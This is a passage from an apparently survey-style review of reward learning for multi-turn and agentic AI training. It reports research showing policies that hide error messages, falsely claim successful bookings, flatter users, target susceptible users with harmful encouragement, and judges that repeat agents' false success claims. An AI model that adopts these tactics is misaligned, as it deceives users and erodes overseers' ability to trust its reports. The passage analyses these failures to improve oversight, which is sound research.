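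MONA removes the incentive to steer towards unfamiliar states, but it doesn't make a reward model more accurate in them. In the checklist example, the 95 points from later turns no longer count in favour of starting a checklist, but the spurious 5 points from the first turn still do. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method can't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that looks up the expected test answers.

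The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and using the outcome as approval. The agent again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. REFUEL and CollabLLM also score a reply by continuing the conversation, so they lack this protection. Yet the shopping experiment in *RLHS* showed that ratings given before the outcome can reward a chatbot for leaving people with false hopes. Using outcomes corrects raters' bad forecasts but also rewards any trick that produces a good-looking outcome. Which risk is greater depends on whether the overseer's forecasts or the measure of the outcome is easier to manipulate.

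A drawback of MONA is that the policy can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In an ordinary conversation, the policy may not learn to ask a useful clarifying question if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. A compromise is to count only the rewards from the next few steps. In a grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, longer horizons made the agent more capable but also more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

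In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, so how much performance MONA would lose in a 20-turn conversation is unknown.

### Simulated users

Training with simulated users adds a second shift, between the simulated conversations in training and the real ones afterwards. If each simulator message has an independent 5% chance of being one that no real user would send, 64% of 20-turn conversations contain at least one such message. This share can rise during training because the policy learns to elicit whatever replies lead to a high score.

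The two shifts can also combine when a reward model fitted to real conversations has to score simulated ones, where it may be less accurate. In Baldo and colleagues' multi-turn experiment, the reward model scored transcripts that began with a real conversation and continued with a simulated patient. Benchmark scores also fell in the single-turn version, which used only recorded conversations, so the simulator can't be the whole reason for the decline.

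Farquhar and colleagues point out that training in an imperfect simulator gives a policy no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. If simulated customers never lose patience, the policy can't learn to wear people down until they accept a bad offer, but it also won't learn to be brief with impatient customers.

CollabLLM's study with 201 participants showed that gains from training with simulated users can carry over to real people, but it didn't measure how much of the gain was lost. Researchers could measure this by letting one trained policy talk to both simulated and real users, and comparing the learned reward with independent human judgements in each case. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a policy trained on a learned reward over many turns.

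## Evaluators who see only part of an episode and users who can be influenced

New comparisons can correct a reward model only if the people making them see what the policy did and judge it by standards that the policy hasn't changed. But an evaluator may read an agent's final message without seeing the commands the agent ran, and a user may come to like an answer because of the conversation that led to it. Showing people more of the episode helps only with the first problem, because a user whose preferences have changed may know exactly what happened and still approve of it.

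### Scores that follow the evaluator's belief

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong movement. Tool use routinely creates similar gaps in what evaluators see. For example, people who rate a chatbot's answer usually haven't seen the web pages it read.

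Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what reward learning does with such judgements. After a trajectory $\tau$, the evaluator sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file. Let $B(\tau' \mid o)$ be the probability the evaluator gives to each trajectory $\tau'$ that might have produced it. The evaluator then judges by the expected return under this belief:

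$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o)\, G(\tau')$$

where $G(\tau')$ is the true return. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. A standard algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ (up to a constant). It therefore trains the policy to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's episodes, instead of the true expected return $J(\pi)$.

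Suppose a task is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest agent succeeds 60% of the time and always logs the result, so evaluators give it an average of 0.6. Another agent succeeds only 50% of the time but suppresses every error message. Evaluators see no errors in its logs, estimate a 90% chance of success, and give it 0.9. Training therefore favours the second agent, even though it succeeds less often.

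Distrusting clean logs can also reward an agent for burdening users. Suppose evaluators assign only a 40% chance of success to an episode with a clean log. The agent that hides errors would then score 0.4, less than the honest agent. But a third agent that always succeeds, and leaves a clean log without hiding anything, would also score 0.4. It could raise its score to 0.7 by making users read a long report that proves its success, if the burden of reading subtracts 0.3.

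| Agent | Evaluators' trust in a clean log | True return | Evaluators' score | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs every result | 90% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides errors | 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Succeeds quietly | 40% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Succeeds and writes a long report | 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns average the evaluators' errors in each direction. Lang and colleagues write them as $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ and use them to define two failures:

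- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. The agent that hides errors does this relative to the honest one.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower true return $J$. The agent that writes long reports does this relative to the quiet one.

They compare overjustification to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work. The adviser learns more about that work, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

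Their main theorem concerns a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$, and a truly optimal policy that is not best by $J_{\text{obs}}$. Relative to the truly optimal policy, the other one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be larger. Either $\bar E^+$ went up, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^-$ went down, which is overjustification. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it learns from the same choices.

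The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It also assumes that evaluators choose according to a Bradley-Terry model based on expected return, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic. The analysis doesn't cover agents that tell the evaluator a false result, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and reports gains that don't exist.

If evaluators knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. They would know that a clean log from the second agent means success only half the time. In practice, their trust in clean logs may have been justified when training began but become outdated as the policy learned to hide errors.

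Lang and colleagues tested the theory in two small software-installation tasks with simulated evaluators. In one, the agent could redirect error messages to keep them out of the log. In the other, it could turn on verbose output to prove that an installation had worked. The trained policies changed their behaviour at the predicted levels of trust, except in four cases in the second task.

### Working back from what evaluators believed

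If developers know what evaluators believe, they can account for those beliefs when they fit the reward. In the example, evaluators give 1 to a logged success, 0 to a logged failure and 0.9 to a clean log. A developer who knows that evaluators see a 90% chance of success behind a clean log can explain the 0.9 as $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0$. The fitted reward then gives 1 to a hidden success and 0 to a hidden failure. If the training system can check the actual result, the agent that hides errors gets its true average reward of 0.5.

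This explanation assumes that hiding makes no difference to the value of a success or a failure. Without that assumption, the data require only that

$$0.9\,h + 0.1\,f = 0.9$$

where $h$ is the reward for a hidden success and $f$ is the reward for a hidden failure. The values $h = 1$ and $f = 0$ fit, but so do $h = 0$ and $f = 9$, which would train the policy to fail in secret. More comparisons of the same kind can't rule this out.

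Lang and colleagues characterise this ambiguity exactly. Apart from a constant, it consists of every change to the return that some reward function can produce and that leaves the evaluator's expected return the same for every observation. In four test settings, ordinary reward learning never found the best policy. Learning with the correct belief model found it in three, but ambiguity remained in one of those three, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. When no ambiguity remains, small mistakes in the belief model cause only small mistakes in the learned return.

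The main difficulty is specifying the beliefs. For a twenty-turn episode, $B$ would have to contain a probability for every transcript that might lie behind what the evaluator saw, and it could differ from one person to the next. People don't think this way. Lang and Forré propose that they think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. The true return is then a weighted sum of the features that are present, and the evaluator's score is the same sum over the features they *believe* are present:

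$$G(\tau) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\tau)\, w_i, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, w_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the actual strength of feature $i$, $\epsilon_i$ is the strength the evaluator perceives and $w_i$ is how much the evaluator values it.

Suppose a working program is worth 1 and a security flaw subtracts 2. An evaluator overlooks the flaw in a working program and gives it a score of 1. If this is the only program with a flaw, a learner can't tell from its score how much the evaluator dislikes flaws, and could even infer that they are desirable. Now suppose the evaluator notices a flaw in another working program and gives it −1. The learner can infer that $w = -2$ for flaws and correct the first program's score to −1. Evaluators therefore must notice each kind of problem in some episodes, though not every time, and the learner has to know which flaws they noticed.

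Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can replace the true one, provided that a linear map translates both actual and perceived features correctly and the data leave no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as this richer set. The method would work in two stages:

1. One version of the model represents what the evaluator understood from the observation. A linear function of this representation learns to predict the evaluator's scores.
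2. A more capable or better-informed version represents the full trajectory. The same linear function then produces the reward for training the policy.

The hardest part is making the first version miss what the evaluator missed. If the evaluator only lacked information, developers can give the model just what the evaluator saw. In the running example, the reward model would learn from logged errors that failure is bad, and could later apply this to errors the evaluators never saw. A standard reward model trained on episodes that include the hidden errors would instead learn that evaluators approve of them.

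It is harder to imitate an evaluator who saw the relevant code but didn't understand it. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They ran no experiments, and they call this the most speculative part of the proposal because a model can imitate a person's answers without internally sharing that person's blind spots.

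A simpler approach is to check some episodes fully. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few labour-intensive judgements of this kind with many quick ones. In the first example, if a share $q$ of episodes gets a full check, the agent that hides errors averages $0.5q + 0.9(1-q)$. This falls below the honest agent's 0.6 only when $q$ exceeds 75%. Far fewer checks would be enough if evaluators also learned from them to distrust clean logs in the other episodes.

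### Training on users' ratings

Users' ratings cost developers nothing, and users know better than anyone what they wanted. But users usually see less than a professional evaluator could, and the policy can influence them because it interacts with them directly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studies what a model learns from such ratings.

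The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with prior safety training, and had it talk with users simulated by other language models. Each conversation had one or two exchanges, and the simulated users gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
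|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

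The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking task is a case of deceptive inflation, because users couldn't see the failed tool call. In the advice task, the model's answer affected what the user did next, which affected later ratings.

Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. The susceptible users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the effect didn't require such an obvious clue.

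Training can find such a small group because encouraging only its members raises the average rating. For example, suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's chance of giving a thumbs-up from 30% to 90%, but lowers everyone else's from 70% to 10%. A model that encourages nobody gets a thumbs-up in 69.2% of conversations, and one that encourages everybody gets 11.6%. A model that encourages only the susceptible 2% gets 70.4%. The training objective does not penalize this targeting, and a developer who looks only at average ratings would see a slight improvement.

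Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They improved the benchmark scores, however, so a developer relying on those scores could have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

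The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, act as a judge and remove conversations in which the policy behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking task, the policy stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and political tasks, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

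Reading the model's reasoning may not solve the problem. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how many real users would do so, but they show that a small group can be enough to produce these effects. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two steps. These results are therefore not evidence that longer conversations are safer or more dangerous.

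Paid evaluators offer some protection because the policy usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share. Such weaknesses do exist, as shown by a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that Williams and colleagues cite, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about answers to factual and programming questions.

### Whose preferences count

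A user who is glad to have received false confirmation of a booking will change their mind on learning the truth. A user who has come to want something different may not. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the decision process to cover this case. The person has an internal state $\theta_t$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the policy's actions can change it:

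$$p(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The person evaluates each step with a reward function $R_\theta$ that depends on this internal state. Kausik and colleagues use a similar structure in their theory of hidden reward states, but they assume that the reward at each step should come from the person's state at that step. Carroll and colleagues treat this as one of several options.

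In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially dislikes them, and each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences. The first one turns him into a believer, and by a believer's preferences each showing is worth +100. Showing him nothing is worth 0. Over five steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the evaluating:

| Preferences that count | Total reward | Conspiracy theories at every step | None |
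|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interaction | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | −500 | 0 |
| At each moment | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| After the interaction | $\sum_t R_{\theta_T}$ | 500 | 0 |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use something like the preferences at each moment. Ordinary RLHF for chat models is closer to the last row, since people judge a response after reading it. A reward model that developers fit to one user at the start and never update would use the preferences in the first row.

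Counting only the original preferences gives the right result for Bob, but it can also trap people. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developers learn his preferences, the system will keep him believing them and pull him back if he starts to doubt. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences may support the unhealthy thinking that the client came to overcome. Original preferences can even give a system a reason to change someone. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and leaves him permanently unhappy.

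We can't determine which row of the table is right from data about Bob, because even if we knew exactly what he wants in each state, we could still disagree about which of his preferences should count. A reluctant pupil who dislikes the first piano lesson and then comes to love playing could have the same rewards as Bob, but many people would say that the later preferences count in this case. They judge the two cases differently because they have different views of whether the influence was legitimate, and that is a value judgement. Developers make this judgement whenever they decide when to collect ratings and which ones to use, even if they don't discuss it.

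Changing the time horizon doesn't avoid the question. If only the current step counts and Bob evaluates it as it happens, the system gains nothing by converting him. With three or more steps, the later rewards outweigh the initial −100. Misleading headlines, however, attract clicks at once but lose readers' trust over time, so a system with a short horizon will use them and one with a longer horizon may not. Methods such as MONA, which ignore later rewards, can therefore remove some incentives to influence people but not all of them.

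Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. This protects Bob, but the system can do nothing for him. The same objective might also rule out a tutor or therapist whose purpose is to change how someone thinks, if even one earlier or later version of the person would object.

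### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable answers. The company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the evidence that they contributed is only suggestive.

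It is clearer how the checks before release failed. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. Asking more users whether they approve of a model is a poor safeguard if users' approval is part of the problem.

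OpenAI describes training in which the model answers a prompt and reward signals rate that answer, so the incident didn't require a policy that plans over many turns. The incident also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's lasting preferences, since people may have liked agreeable answers all along.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users later discover that flattering advice was bad, just as ratings given after the outcome helped in the *RLHS* shopping experiment. But giving more weight to long-term satisfaction doesn't protect someone like Bob, who remains satisfied because the system has changed what he wants.

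### How far conversations move people

Political persuasion experiments directly measure how much a chatbot can change people's views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, conversations of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

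A chatbot that someone uses every day could also try to influence them gradually, by arguing for a view a little at a time without saying so. A six-minute conversation can't show whether this would change people's views more or less.

A chatbot that agrees with users may do little to entrench their political views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed a chatbot to strengthen or weaken people's stated views over several turns. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it.

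These experiments are only limited evidence about training on user ratings, partly because the chatbot followed researchers' instructions when it tried to strengthen or weaken people's views. A policy trained on ratings can try many approaches and keep those that earn higher ratings.

A policy may also be able to raise its ratings without changing what users want. The simulated users in the booking task wanted the same trip before and after the conversation, and the model raised its ratings only by misinforming them about whether that trip was booked.

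Averages can hide large effects on a few people. If 2% of users moved by 50 percentage points and everyone else stayed the same, the average change would be 1 point. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to single out 2% of users. They consider it very costly and ethically difficult to test this with real people, because it would mean repeatedly training a model on their ratings and checking whether it learned to harm the most susceptible.

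## How accurately reward models judge long agent episodes

Developers often have another model read long agent episodes because reading them takes people so much time. According to *SWE-Critix* (2026), the record of one coding task can contain hundreds of user inputs, model responses and results. A model can read all of them, so it may catch things a hurried human evaluator would skip, but it can also misjudge what it reads.

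Researchers test reward models on episodes that have trusted labels from experts, automatic checks or a panel of other models. In a pairwise test, the reward model picks the better of two attempts at the same task, so random guessing is right half the time. In a classification test, it classifies a single attempt as a success or a failure. Its precision is the share of episodes it classifies as successes that really succeeded, and its recall is the share of successful episodes that it classifies as successes.

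These tests don't involve training a policy. To find out whether a judge works as a reward, researchers have to train an agent on its scores and then measure the agent's performance independently of the judge, which takes far more resources.

### Why a good ranking can give bad training

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for coding agents. Using either model to pick the best of several attempts at a task raised the success rate by almost the same amount (4.7% and 4.5%). But reinforcement learning went smoothly with one model and collapsed with the other.

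A small example shows how this can happen. An agent makes four attempts at a task, and two of them solve it.

| | Solved | Solved | Failed | Failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Model B's scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Both models rank a successful attempt first. But GRPO subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, so training on model B's scores reinforces both failures and discourages one of the successes. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, captures this difference. It is 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B, the same as for random scores.

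Of the two real models, the one that made training collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower than the other and three times the calibration error. Calibration is how well scores match success rates. For instance, about 90% of the episodes that score 0.9 should be successes. Because the model was worse on both measures, the experiment can't show whether the lower AUC or the poorer calibration caused the collapse. Even a model with a high AUC on a test set may have a lower one during training, because training shifts the distribution of episodes.

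*RewardBench 2* (2025), a general benchmark for reward models, likewise concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results. The results from *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) look more encouraging. Across five models, accuracy on this benchmark had a 0.98 correlation with the performance of a web agent that used the models' scores to choose what to explore next. But the agent did not train on those scores. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also measures how well a judge selects among finished attempts, in coding, robotics and medicine.

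### A benchmark for agents that use tools

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, introduce Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of complete trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools. The pairs cover four situations:

- The agent has to plan and carry out a task with several parts.
- A tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to recover.
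- The user asks for something harmful, sometimes after a long harmless exchange.
- None of the available tools can help with the request.

About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various models. The researchers produced the rest by introducing errors, for example by editing the text of a good attempt so that it ignores a changed requirement. They also balanced length and style, so a judge can't succeed just by preferring longer answers.

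The labels come from a panel of three model judges, which scored each trajectory from 1 to 5. A further review dealt with large disagreements, and a separate check compared the two trajectories in each pair directly. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.86, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures show that people can apply the criteria consistently, but they don't measure how often people agreed with the panel.

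Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of judge. A scalar reward model takes one trajectory and outputs a number. A generative reward model is a language model trained to compare answers, and it usually writes out its reasoning before choosing. The third kind is a general language model prompted to compare the two trajectories. Wang and colleagues gave the last two kinds every pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever trajectory comes first.

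| Judge | Kind | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | No suitable tool | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 65% | 70% | 59% | 67% | 69% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Scalar | 61% | 75% | 57% | 65% | 66% |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 62% | 67% | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted | 69% | 74% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 46% | 69% | 85% | 70% | 69% |

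The table includes the judge with the highest average of each kind. Their averages are too close to rank them, since the safety test has only 51 pairs and the hard planning test has 73. Qwen-Plus also produced some of the trajectories, which may have affected its result.

The differences between tasks matter more. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did no better than guessing on hard planning. The scalar models did fairly well on error recovery, where error messages in the transcript give clear clues, but none got more than 59% of the safety pairs right. A developer who chose a judge by its average score could end up with one that barely distinguishes a proper refusal from harmful help.

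### Accuracy and length

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as episodes get longer.

| Turns | Prompted models | Scalar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 60% | 57% |
| 6 to 15 | 63% | 58% |
| 16 to 20 | 72% | 65% |
| 21 to 30 | 64% | 58% |
| 31 or more | 66% | 52% |

Accuracy is low on short episodes partly because of the type of task. Episodes without a suitable tool average only about two turns and are hard for many judges to assess. Beyond 30 turns, the scalar models do little better than guessing, while the prompted models keep about the same accuracy.

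Measuring length in tokens gives the opposite impression. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Here the prompted models declined most, probably because they have to read both trajectories at once. But the longest single trajectory in the benchmark has fewer than 30,000 tokens, including the tool descriptions, and the average for every task group is below 7,000. Very few pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens, so there is little evidence for this drop.

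An episode may also be too long for a reward model to process. Earlier reward models for software agents mostly accepted up to 32,000 tokens, and Shum and colleagues found that only 12.5% of their trajectories fit within that limit. When they raised the limit to 256,000, all of them fit, and the success rate of the attempt that the reward model chose from 32 rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

### What the judges overlook

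In one of Plan-RewardBench's safety episodes, an assistant has been helping hospital staff with checklists and technical faults when the user asks for a script to switch off a badge check on the hospital's kiosks. The assistant refuses in one version and writes the script in the other. The scoring rules give the version with the script the lowest possible score, however helpful the assistant was before.

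The judges often failed to apply this rule, tending to overlook a violation at the end of an episode after many good turns. Rewards summed over turns have the same weakness. If each of 30 harmless turns can earn up to 1 point, the penalty for a violation has to be about 30 points to guarantee that no episode with a violation outscores a clean one.

Wang and colleagues also found that judges preferred an agent that refused because it lacked the tools to one that refused because the request was harmful. An agent trained on these judgments might comply with harmful requests once it has the tools. When no tool was useful, the judges often marked down a direct answer and rewarded needless tool calls, so a policy could raise its score by making more needless calls. The judges also gave credit for retrying a failed command, even if the agent hadn't changed it. When the user changed the request halfway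 through, weak judges favoured the agent that completed the original plan.

These descriptions come from reading examples, so they don't show how common each error is. The judges were still useful for choosing among attempts. In a separate tool-use test, an agent made four attempts at each task. Choosing one at random gave a score of 49.3, Qwen-Plus's choices gave 55.1, and perfect choices would have given 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half the possible gain. However, training an agent on the same verdicts could teach it to make needless tool calls, which can't happen when the judge only chooses among existing attempts.

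### Judging what an agent remembers

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge the running summaries that some agents use instead of a full transcript. The benchmark has 2,400 pairs, with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The judge sees the original material, two versions of how the summary developed, and the result of each. The researchers created the worse versions by adding irrelevant material, removing important information or skipping updates.

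Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of 13 judges, at 74.8%. On long reasoning tasks, it chose the better memory more than 90% of the time when the other had lost important information. When the other only contained irrelevant material, its accuracy was 48% in one setting and 53% in another, about the same as guessing.

The judges also tended to choose whichever version came first when both led to the right answer and only the quality of the memory differed. When only one version led to the right answer, they usually gave the same verdict after the order was reversed. They may therefore have relied mainly on the final answer. Developers can often check that without a judge, so a learned reward would have added the most information about memory quality, where the judges were least reliable.

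Most judges remained above 50% accuracy up to 64,000 tokens when the options were shown in a fixed order, but most of those tested in both orders became inconsistent beyond 32,000 tokens. Model size did not reliably predict performance. Qwen3-4B did better than the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B, although part of the difference may be due to formatting, because Tang and colleagues counted answers they couldn't parse as wrong. Adding a short topic label to each memory update helped the judges.

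### Web, desktop and software agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the similarly named Agent-RewardBench, compares expert verdicts on web agents with those of 12 language-model judges and of the written rules that web benchmarks normally use. Six experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories. In a sample where two experts reviewed each trajectory, they agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

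| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, the judge with the highest precision | 69.8% | 83.1% |

The rules rejected almost half of the successful attempts. In one case, they required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. On the WebArena benchmark, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-VL (42% against 33%), but the rules gave GPT-4o the lower score (26% against 30%). An automatic check that rejects good work can also be a poor reward.

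The language models made the opposite mistake of accepting failed episodes. About three in ten of the episodes GPT-4o judged successful were failures. Some judges accepted the agent's account of what it had done. One agent, for example, failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn that claiming success is enough. Warnings about harmful side effects were even less reliable, and about 93% of those from GPT-4o mini were false alarms.

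Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, 73% of the accepted episodes are real successes, but if it succeeds 10% of the time, only 31% are. Such low rates are realistic. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), 10 of the 62 customer-service episodes in the test set were successes. A judge's acceptances are therefore least reliable early in training, when most attempts fail.

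The judges in Lù and colleagues' study are now old, and developers have since trained judges for agents. The SWE-Critix judge classified 57% of held-out coding trajectories correctly before reinforcement learning and 78% after. Newer benchmarks also test how well judges assess single steps. *CUARewardBench* (2025) covers agents that operate desktop software and, according to *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), labels their key good and bad actions. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduced CUAStepBench, which labels every step in episodes from 177 applications.

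SeekJudge also worked for training a policy, which is the more important test. Its judge turns an episode into a text timeline, then searches the timeline and examines relevant screenshots one at a time. Agents trained on its scores did at least as well on test tasks as agents trained on the benchmark's own rules, which the paper describes as the first such result for a model-based reward. This shows that a learned reward can replace handwritten checks in at least some computer tasks.

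### Learned scores alongside passing tests

Tests for a coding task show whether the finished program works, but they can't distinguish between two attempts that both pass or both fail. Shum and colleagues therefore add a learned score $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the issue is solved} \\ s & \text{if the attempt is finished but wrong} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the attempt is unfinished} \end{cases}$$

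A failed attempt can never score higher than a successful one. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same limit to its rewards, but the current policy compares its own attempts, so the method needs no separate reward model.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the combined reward led to a success rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The table gives success rates on other benchmarks.

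| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Learned score only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated learned score only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

A good learned score worked about as well as the tests, and a bad one did much worse. A good score is therefore valuable for tasks that have no tests. However, the reward model was trained on test results rather than people's judgements, so these experiments don't show that it detects qualities the tests miss.

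Keeping successes above failures also protects only partly against errors in the learned score. Suppose four attempts all pass, with total rewards of 1.90, 1.88, 1.86 and 1.84. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it turns these differences into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Whenever all attempts pass, the learned score alone determines what the policy learns, so small errors in it can have large effects.

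Huang and colleagues use their judge only to select episodes for a coding agent to imitate, and they select 500 in each version of the experiment. The judge gives equal weight to whether the agent follows a sensible workflow, gains useful information, plans from earlier findings, and avoids errors and loops.

| How training episodes were chosen | Problems solved | Episodes with an avoidable error | Average turns |
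|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Tests, and a judge choosing among 3 actions | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Tests, and a judge choosing among 5 actions | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
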